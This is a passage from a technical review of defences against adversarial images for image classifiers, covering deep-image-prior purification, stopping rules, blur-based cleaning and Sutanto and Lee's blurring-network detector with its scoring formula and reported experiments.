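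HGD may fail on noise such as BIM's because it is stronger, not because it is unfamiliar, since DeepFool makes its noise as small as possible. But strength doesn't explain HGD's score on CW very well. The tandem priors did nearly as well on CW and DeepFool as on clean pictures, which suggests that both kinds of noise were easy to remove, yet HGD scored 80.8% on DeepFool and 15.3% on CW. A denoiser trained on attacks can evidently depend on details of the noise that hardly matter to a method without such training.

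The tandem priors' more even scores are therefore evidence that the deep image prior also works against new attack algorithms within this family. The protection still varies with the attack, since their score dropped 20 points on BIM. None of the attacks added a sticker, warped the image or changed only a few pixels.

The method also lowers accuracy on clean pictures, by 19.2 points compared with 4.7 for HGD. The tandem priors raised average accuracy across the five attacks from 2.4% to 60.3%. If all mistakes are equally bad, cleaning every picture is worthwhile only when about a quarter or more of the incoming pictures are adversarial. A defender who expects attacks to be rare would do better to clean or reject only the suspicious pictures, which requires a detector.

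### When to stop

All these methods need to stop the fit at a good moment, but the defender has no clean copy to compare the output with. In *Early Stopping for Deep Image Prior*, Wang and colleagues (2023) criticize most earlier work on image restoration for reporting the best output reached during the fit without explaining how to find it in practice. They decide when to stop by tracking the running variance of the outputs, which measures how much recent outputs differ from each other.

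That rule is meant to find the best-looking picture, but a defender needs the right label, which can appear at a different step. For example, ResNet18 correctly classified the output for the attacked knife image while it was still very blurry.

Dai, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *DIPDefend*, proposed a rule for adversarial images. At each step t, DIPDefend computes p_t, the PSNR between the output and the attacked picture. This value rises quickly while the network reproduces broad shapes, which hold most of a picture's energy, and then levels off. DIPDefend looks for the point where it levels off and hopes that the network has not yet reproduced much of the noise. Because p_t jitters, the method smooths it with two equations, given here in the form that Lee and Yang (2022) use in *Performance Improvement of Image-Reconstruction-Based Defense against Adversarial Attack*:

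$$s_t = \alpha p_t + (1-\alpha)(s_{t-1} + b_{t-1})$$

$$b_t = \beta(s_t - s_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1}$$

Here s_t is the smoothed PSNR and b_t is its recent trend. The constants α and β set how quickly each responds to new values. DIPDefend stops as soon as s_t falls.

It may seem odd to wait for a fall when the network is still approaching its target. The explanation is that the smoothed curve has momentum. Subtracting s_{t−1} from both sides of the first equation gives

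$$s_t - s_{t-1} = \alpha(p_t - s_{t-1}) + (1-\alpha)\,b_{t-1}$$

While the trend b is positive, s can fall only if it has already risen above the actual PSNR, p. It rises above p when p levels off but the earlier trend keeps pushing s up. Smaller constants make s react more slowly, so the fit usually runs longer. When the fit stops therefore depends on the constants as well as the image.

Lee and Yang measured how much this matters using 500 ImageNet pictures, the ResNet50 classifier and FGSM attacks. Without a defence, accuracy was 17.4% at a noise budget of 2, 3.0% at 8 and 2.4% at 16.

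| α | β | Average steps | Time per picture | Accuracy, ε = 2 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 250 | 24 s | 13.0% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 583 | 57 s | 38.6% | 38.0% | 34.4% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 923 | 89 s | 49.2% | 48.2% | 45.8% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2,514 | 244 s | 65.4% | 61.8% | 52.2% |

At the weakest budget, the same rule gives between 13% and 65% accuracy, depending on two numbers that the defender has to choose in advance. The worst results, after about 250 steps, have little to do with the attack. Accuracy there is nearly identical at all three budgets, so the classifier must be failing because the output is too blurry. With the slowest setting, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 72.2% to 66.0%. Accuracy on weakly attacked pictures was 65.4%, so reconstruction causes nearly all the remaining loss there too.

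No single setting suits every picture. Lee and Yang found that at least one of the four settings led to the right label 69.2%, 66.4% and 61.8% of the time for the three budgets. A defender can't reach these figures without knowing the right label, but they show that a better choice for each picture would help most against strong noise.

They also tried an ordinary blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The best blur for each budget gave 57.8%, 48.2% and 38.6%. Blurring is much simpler than the deep image prior and takes very little computation, yet at the weakest budget it provides most of the same benefit, coming within 8 points of a four-minute fit. The deep image prior's lead grows to almost 14 points at the two stronger budgets, so it does more than blur the image.

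### Watching where the label changes

In *Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) propose tracking the classifier's labels directly instead of relying on PSNR, as DIPDefend does. They argue that PSNR doesn't measure the classifier's decision, which is what the defender cares about. If an attack such as CW has pushed a picture only just over the boundary between two classes, the PSNR curve may show no distinctive change when the output crosses back to the wrong side.

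The method first runs the full fit, 1,000 steps for CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for ImageNet, and classifies 200 evenly spaced outputs. For a typical attacked picture, the output gets an arbitrary label while it is blurry, then the right label, and finally the attacker's label as the network reproduces the noise. The method then looks for neighbouring outputs with different labels, ignoring the first 50 steps and any output whose structural similarity (SSIM) to the incoming picture is below 0.7, where 1 means identical.

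For each change of label, the method mixes the two neighbouring outputs to find a picture x_b on the boundary, where the classifier gives both labels the same score:

$$x_b = a\,x_t + (1-a)\,x_{t+1}$$

It finds the mixing weight a by trying values between 0 and 1. It then takes a step away from the incoming picture x′:

$$x_m = x_b + \beta(x_b - x')$$

where the step size β, unrelated to DIPDefend's β, is 0.5. Finally, it averages the results for the last 15 changes of label and gives the average to the classifier. If the label never changes, it averages the last 15 of the fit's outputs instead.

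A short calculation shows what the step away from x′ does. The incoming picture is x + δ, the clean picture plus the adversarial noise. Suppose that the boundary picture still lacks some detail d and contains a share ρ of the noise, so x_b = x − d + ρδ. Then

$$x_m = x - (1+\beta)\,d + \big((1+\beta)\rho - \beta\big)\,\delta$$

With β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.39, the share of noise falls from 39% to 8.5%, but the missing detail grows by half. Averaging 15 pictures can reduce errors that vary between them, though it can't restore detail that all of them lack.

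The method also cannot distinguish a change from the right label to a wrong one from the reverse. With an attacked picture, the last change is usually to the attacker's label, so stepping back helps. But the label of a clean picture may last change when the network restores enough detail for the classifier to recognise the object, and stepping back could then bring back the wrong label. Ignoring blurry outputs makes this less likely.

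Ding and colleagues tested 1,000 pictures from each dataset against six attacks. Their published averages cover the clean pictures and 14 combinations of attack and strength. Their method averaged 79.9% on CIFAR-10 and 68.7% on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% and 55.0% for DIPDefend. However, DIPDefend's individual CIFAR-10 scores average about 72.5%, not the published 71.5%, so the gap on that dataset is slightly smaller.

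The table below gives the individual ImageNet scores, which are more informative. The first four attacks have a noise budget of 8/255, while CW and DDN are designed to add as little noise as possible. NRP is a network trained to remove adversarial noise. The super-resolution defence combines a conventional noise filter with a pre-trained network that sharpens pictures.

| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | BIM | MI-FGSM | CW | DDN |
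|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 5.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 1% |
| NRP | 86.7% | 18.5% | 13.3% | 2.2% | 3.3% | 82.1% | 59.5% |
| Super-resolution | 73.3% | 43.7% | 49.3% | 53.3% | 38.2% | 70.7% | 70.5% |
| DIPDefend | 73.0% | 32.7% | 49.1% | 48.7% | 32.9% | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Label-change method | 84.5% | 39.4% | 67.8% | 61.2% | 33.7% | 82.7% | 82.8% |

Like HGD, NRP performs unevenly across attacks, with 82.1% on CW and 2.2% on BIM. Neither method based on the deep image prior drops that low on any attack, but nor does the super-resolution defence, which uses a trained network, so consistent performance across attacks is not unique to untrained networks. Super-resolution does depend more on the pictures. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures its accuracy was only 45.2%, compared with 85.6% for Ding and colleagues' method.

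FGSM and MI-FGSM remain the hardest attacks to clean up, although PGD does more damage to an undefended classifier. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount, so it probably leaves more total noise than PGD does at the same limit. If so, an attack's strength against an undefended classifier is a poor guide to its strength after cleaning, and defenders who test only the strongest known attack may miss one that does more damage after cleaning.

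The CIFAR-10 results support the criticism of DIPDefend, whose accuracy was 83.2% on clean pictures and 71.2% on pictures attacked with CW. On ImageNet, CW lowered its accuracy by only 2.5 points, from 73.0% to 70.5%, which doesn't support the criticism. Ding and colleagues' method improved both ImageNet scores by about the same amount, which suggests that it does better mainly because it damages pictures less.

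Its settings also matter less than DIPDefend's constants. The average stayed between 76% and 79% when Ding and colleagues varied the similarity threshold, the step size and two other settings. Network size made more difference. Against PGD on CIFAR-10, a medium-sized network reached 79% after 750 or 1,000 steps, and a larger one never got above 73%. A defender would still have to make such choices without knowing the attack. Ding and colleagues also tested the much harder case of attackers who know about the defence.

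Even this method would raise many false alarms if used as a detector. Clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 85.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 90.3% to 84.5% on ImageNet, so at least 7.3% and 5.8% of clean pictures lost a correct label. A detector that flags every changed label would flag all of these pictures. Label changes late in the fit might be a better warning sign, but Ding and colleagues don't report how often they occur with clean pictures.

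### Later alternatives

The most common methods for removing adversarial noise now use pre-trained image generators, according to *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) traces one version of the idea to work from 2018, which found that most adversarial images are improbable given the training data. A trained generator can make them more like ordinary pictures. Training the generator takes no examples of attacks, but it does take a large collection of pictures similar to those the classifier will receive.

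The leading generators are diffusion models, which create pictures by removing random noise step by step. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that these models clean adversarial images much better than earlier methods, but that the best number of steps is still hard to find. Deciding when to stop is evidently a problem for trained networks as well as untrained ones.

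Lin and colleagues prefer to avoid pre-trained generators because these adapt poorly to pictures from other sources. They also doubt that closely fitting the attacked picture can remove the noise, since adversarial noise often resembles ordinary features of a picture and the fit will eventually reproduce it. They instead represent the picture with a tensor network, a set of small arrays of numbers that are combined to approximate the whole picture.

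It starts with a much smaller version of the picture. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, and this makes adversarial noise look more like ordinary random noise. Lin and colleagues confirmed this on 512 ImageNet pictures. The method then builds up to full size. At each larger size, it minimises

$$\|x_d - (\hat y + \delta^*)\|_2 + \|P_d(y_{d-1}) - \hat y\|_2$$

where x_d is the attacked picture at that size, ŷ is the reconstruction, and P_d(y_{d−1}) is the previous reconstruction enlarged. The extra term δ* stands for possible noise of limited size. It lets the method account for part of the attacked picture without copying that part into ŷ, while the second term keeps ŷ close to the smaller, cleaner version.

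On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues report that their method is 82.23% accurate on clean pictures and 55.27% accurate under AutoAttack. An ordinary deep image prior is more accurate on clean pictures, at 90.43%, but falls to 38.28% under AutoAttack. That is far worse than Ding and colleagues' method did against any of their fixed attacks on CIFAR-10, although the tests used different set-ups.

Huang's *Incremental Deep Image Prior for Continual Adversarial Defense*, a 2025 student course project from the University of Toronto, is a more direct successor. It fits one network to a series of 50 attacked pictures, where DIPDefend would use 50 networks. The loss penalizes the network if its output for an earlier picture drifts from the cleaned version it first produced. Huang attacked ResNet-50 with PGD and ran five such series. By the end of a series, the network could still produce successful cleaned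 versions of about 60% of the pictures, compared with 3% without the penalty.

That is similar to DIPDefend's success rate with a separate network for each picture. The practical gain is unclear, however, because the method has to store every cleaned picture to compute the penalty, and a defender could just keep those pictures. Remembering earlier attacks also did not help with new ones. After 2,400 steps per picture, the network successfully cleaned 62% of new pictures with or without the penalty.

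### Why the method was too slow for real-time use

A classifier labels a picture in one pass through its network, but a deep image prior needs hundreds or thousands of steps, each with a forward pass to produce an output and a backward pass to work out how to change the weights. Each step depends on the weights from the one before, so extra hardware can process more pictures at once but can't run the steps for one picture in parallel. The usual method starts again from random weights for each new picture.

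Gandhi and Jain needed just under 30 minutes per picture to run 10,000 steps on an older graphics processor, so they tested only 100 pictures. Lee and Yang's most accurate setting took 244 seconds. These times are roughly 0.18 and 0.10 seconds per step. A system that must answer within a tenth of a second would have time for about one step.

Stopping earlier is faster, but the 24-second setting in Lee and Yang's test left pictures so blurry that accuracy was only 13%. They tried to save time by first blurring the attacked picture with filters of increasing size and using the classifier's predictions to guess the true label. DIPDefend then ran with its fastest setting and moved to a slower one only if the result did not match the guess. At the weakest noise budget, this reduced the average time from 244 to 143 seconds and accuracy from 65.4% to 62.6%. Clean pictures still took 159 seconds,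 and accuracy on them fell from 66.0% to 62.1%.

Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy*, use the slow deep image prior only on noisier pictures. Their method, FADDefend, estimates a picture's noise from patches with little fine detail. It compresses pictures with little noise as JPEG files and flips them left to right, which disturbs the adversarial pattern. Noisier pictures first go through 400 steps of a deep image prior. This took 13.6 seconds per picture on average, compared with 31.0 for DIPDefend and 52.9 for an ordinary deep image prior.

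FADDefend was also more accurate than DIPDefend. In tests on ImageNet pictures that ResNet152 had originally classified correctly, the network still correctly classified 94% of clean images with FADDefend and 79% with DIPDefend. Against FGSM at 16/255, the scores were 32% and 14%. Some other scores are odd, such as DIPDefend doing better against BIM at 16/255 than at 2/255, so small differences between individual scores are weak evidence. Zhu and colleagues set the noise threshold by comparing results on adversarial images of different strengths, so FADDefend includes some knowledge of attacks even though its deep image prior has no training.

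Another approach is to speed up the fit. In *Deep Random Projector*, Li and colleagues (2023) report a version of the deep image prior that restores a noisy picture's main structure within one second, which the original couldn't do in ten seconds. They tested it on ordinary noise removal, where restoring the main structure is only the first step. A defence also has to restore enough detail for the classifier without restoring the adversarial noise.

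Sutanto and Lee had noted in their cat experiment that the main drawback was having to fit a network separately to each picture. They hoped that a modest number of steps and a fast graphics processor would be enough. Their later detector reduces the work by starting the fit from a network that can already produce a blurred copy of the picture.

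## How the blurring-network detector works

The detector that Sutanto and Lee published on 30 December 2020 makes a slightly blurred copy of each incoming picture and runs the classifier on both. The classifier should respond similarly to a clean picture and its copy, but differently to an adversarial picture and its copy, because the copy should lack much of the adversarial noise. A blurring network, trained in advance on clean pictures, produces the copy, and a very short deep image prior fit then sharpens it.

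This method only needs the classifier's response to change more for adversarial pictures than for clean ones. Unlike noise removal, it doesn't need the copy to get the right label.

### What blur does to adversarial noise

In a Gaussian blur, the weights given to neighbouring pixels follow a bell curve, so the nearest pixels count most, and the width of the curve, σ, sets the strength of the blur. If G is the blur, x the clean picture and δ the adversarial noise, then

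$$G(x+\delta) = G(x) + G(\delta)$$

The blurred noise G(δ) is close to zero if positive and negative values lie near enough to each other to cancel out.

Cha, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *NCIS*, checked whether they do. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures with PGD at five noise budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, then cut 100 random patches from each of the 5,000 noise patterns. The noise values within a patch averaged roughly zero and were spread symmetrically. This suggested that a plain blur might work as a defence, so they applied a 5×5-pixel filter seven times in a row. The table gives ResNet-152's accuracy on ImageNet against attackers who didn't know about the blur. DI-FGSM is a variant of BIM that randomly varies the picture while computing the noise.

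| Pictures | No defence | Seven blurs | NCIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.3% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| CW (L2) | 9.4% | 60.4% | 64.3% |
| PGD (L2) | 10.7% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| PGD (L∞) | 6.2% | 44.9% | 48.1% |
| MI-FGSM (L∞) | 6.3% | 24.3% | 39.1% |
| DI-FGSM (L∞) | 0.4% | 22.3% | 33.3% |

The blur almost completely undoes the two L2 attacks. Their noise was probably weaker, since PGD's L2 budget is equivalent to about 3 brightness levels per value, while the L∞ attacks could change each value by up to 16. But strength can't fully explain the result, because the blur worked much better on PGD than on MI-FGSM with the same L∞ budget. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) likewise reports that no single filter has proved effective across attack types.

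The blur removes fine-grained noise much better than noise that varies slowly across the image. Cha and colleagues set the filter's σ to two thirds of a pixel. If each noise value were independent of its neighbours, one pass would leave about 43% of the noise's typical size, and seven passes about 16%. Seven passes would leave 2% of a ripple that repeats every 4 pixels, but 94% of one that repeats every 32. An attacker who confines the noise to low frequencies can therefore get most of it through the blur. Chen and colleagues found that low and middle frequencies do much of the damage in attacks on vision transformers, so even an ordinary attack on these models may partly survive.

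Blur is still useful in recent defences. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reduces each picture to a few brightness levels and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. With eight levels, accuracy under the SIA attack was only 6.42%, and adding a Gaussian blur raised accuracy to what blurring achieves by itself.

### What blur does to clean pictures

The same seven passes lowered ResNet-152's accuracy on clean pictures by 15 points, so a detector that flagged every picture whose label changed would wrongly flag at least 15% of the clean ones.

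Blur can also serve as an attack. In *Blurring Fools the Network*, Zhao and Li (2020) blurred 250 ImageNet pictures from five classes and adjusted σ to make three standard classifiers fail. With a 3×3-pixel filter, DenseNet121 misclassified 44.1% of the pictures and ResNet50 misclassified 47.6%. With a 9×9-pixel filter, the rates were 96.1% and 95.2%. These blurs were much stronger than the one in *NCIS* because σ started at 10 pixels, which makes a 9×9 filter almost a plain average.

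Sutanto and Lee use a 5×5-pixel filter but don't report σ, so the strength of their blur is unclear. With σ at two thirds of a pixel, one pass would leave 43% of independent noise. A plain average over the same 25 pixels would leave 20% but damage the picture far more.

### Training the network to blur without changing the response

To reduce the damage, Sutanto and Lee train a network, g_B, to blur pictures in a way that preserves the classifier's response. For each clean training picture x, they minimise

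$$L_{\text{blur}} = \|g_B(x) - G_\sigma * x\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(g_B(x)) - f(x)\|^2$$

Here G_σ ∗ x is the image after a Gaussian blur, and f is the target classifier's response. The first term penalises the network for departing from the blurred image, and the second penalises it for changing the classifier's response. λ balances the two terms, but the paper doesn't report its value.

A simplified case shows how the terms interact. Suppose the classifier has a single response, which the blur lowers by Δ. The network can add a small correction u to the blurred copy, and the response then rises by a·u, where a is the gradient of the response with respect to the pixels. The loss becomes ‖u‖² + λ(Δ − a·u)², and its minimum is at

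$$u = \frac{\lambda\Delta}{1+\lambda\|a\|^2}\,a$$

which leaves a gap of Δ/(1 + λ‖a‖²) in the response. If λ‖a‖² is 9, the correction removes 90% of the gap. The correction points along the classifier's own gradient, so it works like adversarial noise in reverse, with small changes to many pixels that together push the response back to where it was. The network's output may therefore look like an ordinary blurred picture and still get a very different response from the classifier.

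The network is an autoencoder. Three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 128 filters each halve the picture's height and width, and three more layers enlarge it again. A 224×224 picture shrinks to 28×28 with 128 channels, which is still 100,352 numbers, two thirds as many as in the original. Skip connections carry detail directly from the early layers to the late ones.

### The loss it borrows from

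The second term adapts the loss of HGD, the denoiser whose results against new attacks were uneven in Shi and colleagues' comparison. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, designed HGD after an ordinary denoiser, trained to match clean pictures pixel by pixel, had failed. At a noise budget of 16, the ordinary denoiser reduced the average difference from the clean picture to 0.016, from 0.044, but Inception-v3's accuracy was 13.8%, slightly worse than the 14.4% without any defence.

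Liao and colleagues traced the failure through the classifier's layers and called it error amplification. The remaining noise was small in the pixels, but each layer amplified it, and by the top layer it was nearly as large as with the original attack. The blurred pictures in *NCIS* behave similarly. After several passes, attacked pictures were almost as close to the clean originals as blurred clean pictures were, but accuracy on them was still 18 points lower.

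HGD's loss therefore compares the classifier's responses instead of the pixels. The original version sums absolute differences, while Sutanto and Lee's term uses squared differences. With HGD's original loss, accuracy at budget 16 rose to 69.2%, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by only half a point. HGD's outputs contained more pixel noise than the attacked pictures. Liao and colleagues concluded that HGD partly removes the adversarial noise and partly adds a helpful pattern, much like the correction u above.

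To train HGD, Liao and colleagues made 210,000 attacked pictures from 30,000 clean ones, using FGSM and repeated FGSM against three classifiers. They acknowledge that HGD's performance depends on how representative those attacks are. Sutanto and Lee avoid this by training only on clean pictures, but their loss rewards something quite different.

With HGD, the denoiser can't succeed by copying its input, because the attacked picture and the clean picture produce different responses. In the clean-only version, the input is the clean picture, so a perfect copy makes the second term zero, and only the first term discourages copying. If λ is too large, the network will learn to pass pictures through nearly unchanged, including any adversarial noise.

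Cha and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional denoiser to reproduce clean pictures. When they gave it attacked pictures, it reproduced them almost perfectly, including the adversarial noise. NCIS avoids simple copying by using a blind-spot network, which predicts each small block of pixels from its surroundings without access to the block itself. NCIS adds the prediction to a blurred picture to restore some of the lost detail. Sutanto and Lee's network has no blind spot, and its skip connections let fine detail pass easily to the output.

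### Why the response to an adversarial picture should change

The second term trains the network to preserve whatever response the classifier gives to the input. For an adversarial image, that response is wrong. If the network had learned to preserve responses in general, it would also preserve the attacker's label, and the detector would miss the attack.

Sutanto and Lee argue that this won't happen because the network has only been trained on clean pictures. The correction it has learned to add should suit the features of real objects, and the network hasn't been trained to preserve adversarial noise. This is plausible, but it requires the network to generalise to new clean pictures and not to adversarial ones. Nothing in the loss enforces the second condition, and checking it during training would require adversarial pictures.

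Some independent evidence supports the idea that adversarial responses are more fragile. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) removed the middle and high frequencies from pictures and measured how far their features moved inside CLIP. The features of clean pictures hardly moved, even after heavy filtering, and those of pictures with ordinary random noise hardly moved either. The features of adversarial pictures moved abruptly. A detector that looks for this shift doesn't need to know which algorithm made the noise. But the result depends on the attack relying on middle and high frequencies, which an attacker can avoid.

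The blurring network could work as a detector without any further steps. Sutanto and Lee first define a simple score,

$$S = \frac{1}{|f(g_B(x)) - f(x)| + \alpha}$$

where x is now the incoming picture, clean or not, and α is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is high when the two responses are similar. They then add a second stage to improve the result.

### Fitting the network to the incoming picture

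For each incoming picture, the detector copies the blurring network's weights into a deep image prior with the same design. It then takes a few steps with Adam to reduce ‖g_θ(x) − x‖², the same loss as in Sutanto and Lee's cat experiment. The output is slightly blurred at first and gets sharper with each step. Sutanto and Lee set the number of steps by hand, using 10 for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 2 for ImageNet and a set of dog and cat photographs.

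Their notation leaves some doubt about the network's input. In the same sentence, they describe it as both the test image and the blurring network's output. The second would mean blurring the image twice. The formula above uses the simpler reading, in which the test image is both the input and the target.

Sutanto and Lee say this stage improves both noise removal and detection. Under the simplified account of the deep image prior, however, it shouldn't remove any noise, because each step shrinks the difference between the output and the target, which contains all the noise. Any noise the blurring network let through would stay, and the fit would gradually restore the noise the network had removed.

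The fit can still improve detection if it restores useful detail faster than noise. Suppose the blurring network's output contains 50% of a picture's fine detail and 20% of its adversarial noise. If each step restores 30% of the missing detail but only 2% of the missing noise, the first step raises the detail to 65% and the noise to 21.6%.

| Steps | Detail present | Noise present |
|---|---|---|
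| 0 | 50% | 20% |
| 2 | 76% | 23% |
| 10 | 99% | 35% |
| 100 | 100% | 89% |

After 2 or 10 steps of fitting, the response to a clean picture should be much closer to the original response, while an adversarial picture still lacks most of its noise, so the main benefit is fewer false alarms. If noise and detail returned at the same speed, the fit would make attacks harder to detect about as fast as it made clean pictures easier to recognise.

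The noise may not return slowly here. The usual deep image prior starts from random numbers and has to build the noise from scratch. Here the noise is already in the input, and the network only has to stop filtering it out, which the skip connections might make easy. But the steps are very small. With a learning rate of 0.0001, Adam's first step changes each weight by about 0.0001, so after two steps no weight will have moved by much more than 0.0002. The output can still change noticeably because the effects of these small changes add up, as they do with adversarial noise in a picture.

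A fixed number of steps also can't suit every picture, since Alkhouri and colleagues found that the best stopping point varied even among four photographs of cats. Starting from a blurred copy may reduce the variation, but Sutanto and Lee don't measure this effect.

### Whether the training is meta-learning

Sutanto and Lee describe their starting weights as an application of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a way to train a network so that it can learn new tasks in a few steps. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced the method. For each training task i, with its own loss L_i, the method takes a trial step from the current weights θ:

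$$\theta_i' = \theta - a\,\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

where a is the step size. This is the inner loop. An outer loop then adjusts θ to make the losses after the trial steps as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

Ordinary pre-training instead minimises the sum of L_i(θ), the loss before any trial step. This optimises the weights to do well on average as they are, while MAML optimises them to do well after a little more training.

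The difference is clearest in an experiment where each task is to learn a sine wave of unknown height and phase from a few points. Finn and colleagues found that a network trained with MAML could adapt to a new wave from five points, even inferring parts of the curve where it had no data. A network with ordinary pre-training on the same waves couldn't. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) explains why, using a version of the task that includes every phase. Because these waves average to zero everywhere, ordinary pre-training just teaches the network to output zero. A meta-trained network also starts with an output near zero, but its inner layers are ready to produce any of the waves.

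Nichol and colleagues also provide a useful test for what counts as meta-learning. Their algorithm, Reptile, takes k steps on one task and then moves the starting weights part of the way towards the result:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\,(\tilde\theta_i - \theta)$$

where θ̃_i are the weights after the k steps, and ε here is a step size, not a noise budget. If k is 1, this is the same as ordinary training on the average loss. With more steps, the update gains extra terms that favour weights from which progress on one part of a task's data also helps with the rest.

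By this test, Sutanto and Lee's method is ordinary pre-training. They compute L_blur at the current weights and never simulate the short fit that will follow. Their summary of the idea, taking repeated gradient steps on each reconstruction task, describes the case where k is 1. The network also learns to blur pictures during training but later has to reproduce them sharply. Nichol and colleagues point out that classic pre-training often provides a good start for further fitting but doesn't guarantee one.

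The detector doesn't have the problem seen in the sine-wave experiment. There, the input doesn't determine which wave the network should produce, so the tasks conflict. The detector's network receives the picture it has to reproduce, so it could solve every task by copying its input, without any fitting. Meta-learning that only rewarded fast reproduction would therefore favour a network that copies adversarial noise immediately. Pre-training on blurred targets is arguably better for this purpose, because it starts the fit near the picture but without most of its fine noise.

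Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *MetaDIP*, used a real inner loop to train the starting weights of a deep image prior that starts from random input. For each training task, they simulated 20 steps of fitting and adjusted those weights to improve the result. The tasks used pairs of clean and noisy faces. The next table compares the results at the stronger of two noise levels, with image quality in decibels.

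| Starting weights | Steps | Faces | Natural pictures | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 1.04 s |
| Random | 1,000 | 30.6 | 30.1 | 21.6 s |
| Meta-learned | 50 | 30.7 | 30.4 | 0.89 s |

The meta-learned start matches the ordinary method in a twentieth of the steps, which shows that starting weights can make a deep image prior much faster. This supports Sutanto and Lee's basic plan, though the experiment used random noise and not adversarial noise. A version for adversarial detection could reward starting weights from which a few steps restore a clean picture's response. But the training would need examples of adversarial noise, or a good substitute, to make sure that those steps don't restore the noise too.

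The starting weights also make the detector depend on its training pictures, a drawback that an untrained network doesn't have. *Deep Image Prior for Computed Tomography Reconstruction* advises using pre-trained weights only when the training data closely resemble the pictures to be reconstructed. In *MetaDIP*, though, weights trained on faces worked nearly as well on natural pictures. But a blurring network also has to preserve the classifier's response, which is a stricter requirement than good image quality. The copy of an unusual clean picture might lose that response and set off a false alarm.

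### Scoring the change

After the fit, the detector compares the classifier's responses to the incoming picture x and the sharpened copy x̂. It uses the second-to-last layer, presumably the class scores before the classifier turns them into probabilities, since Sutanto and Lee treat each node in it as a class. They take the five nodes with the highest values for the incoming picture, a set they call S₅, and compute

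$$S = \sum_{n \in S_5} \frac{|f_n(\hat x) + f_n(x)|}{|f_n(\hat x) - f_n(x)| + \alpha}$$

Each node adds a large amount if its response hardly changes and a small amount if it changes a lot. In an invented example that ignores α, the incoming picture gives responses of 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Of two possible copies, one lowers these responses slightly and the other changes them a lot.

| Response to the picture | Similar copy | Amount added | Different copy | Amount added |
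|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 39 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 39 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 29 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 39 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 39 | 0.5 | 3 |
| **Score** | | **185** | | **19.5** |

A high score means that the picture is probably clean, and a low score means that it is probably adversarial. Most detectors use the opposite convention, in which a higher score is more suspicious. Sutanto and Lee explain in the text that a small score indicates adversarial noise, but their printed formula classifies a picture as adversarial when its score is above the threshold. Applied as printed, the formula would flag the picture that scored 185 and accept the one that scored 19.5. The inequality must be a misprint, and anyone who implements the detector should reverse it.

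The thresholds are 98 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 74 for the two sets of photographs. If all five responses fell by the same percentage, a fall of about 10% would bring the score below 98, and one of about 13% would bring it below 74. The detector is therefore sensitive to fairly small changes, so the copy has to preserve a clean picture's responses quite accurately.

This score has an advantage over checking for a changed label, because the copy doesn't need to get the right label for the detector to accept a clean picture. Suppose a clean picture's two highest responses are 10 and 9.9, and the copy changes them to 9.5 and 9.6. The label changes, but these two nodes alone add 104 to the score, so the detector accepts the picture. The detector can also flag a picture whose label stays the same. If every response falls by 30%, the label doesn't change, but the score is only about 28, so the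 detector flags the picture.

Apart from the small effect of α, the size of a node's response doesn't affect its weight, although Sutanto and Lee say that the sum in the numerator gives priority to nodes with large responses. If a node's response to the copy is r times its response to the original, the node adds (1 + r)/|1 − r|. In the example, the fall from 10 to 9.5 and the fall from 1 to 0.95 both add 39. The fifth most active node therefore gets the same weight as the first, even though it may be nearly irrelevant to the classifier's answer.

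This makes the score vulnerable to coincidences. In the example with the different copy, suppose the last response had changed from 1 to 0.99 instead of to 0.5. That node alone would add 199, and the total would rise from 19.5 to 215.5, well above both thresholds. The detector would then accept a picture whose strongest response had fallen by 80%. A larger α would limit how much a single node can add, but Sutanto and Lee say only that α is small.

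## What the blurring-network experiments found

*Real-Time Adversarial Attack Detection with Deep Image Prior* tests the detector on four image sets: MNIST's handwritten digits, CIFAR-10's small colour images, photographs of dogs and cats, and ImageNet photographs. The detector's accuracy was about 90% on the dog and cat photographs, but no better than chance on digits with strong noise.

Sutanto and Lee used three attacks, FGSM, BIM and CW, at several strengths. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they tested 10,000 pictures each, half clean and half attacked, with a simple five-layer classifier as the target. The dog and cat test had 500 clean photographs and 500 attacked ones. For ImageNet, they chose one class at random and attacked every picture in it. They say they prepared this test in the same way as *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*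 (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2017), which used equal numbers of clean and attacked pictures, so the ImageNet test was probably half clean too. If it had only attacked pictures, a detector could have scored 100% by flagging everything.

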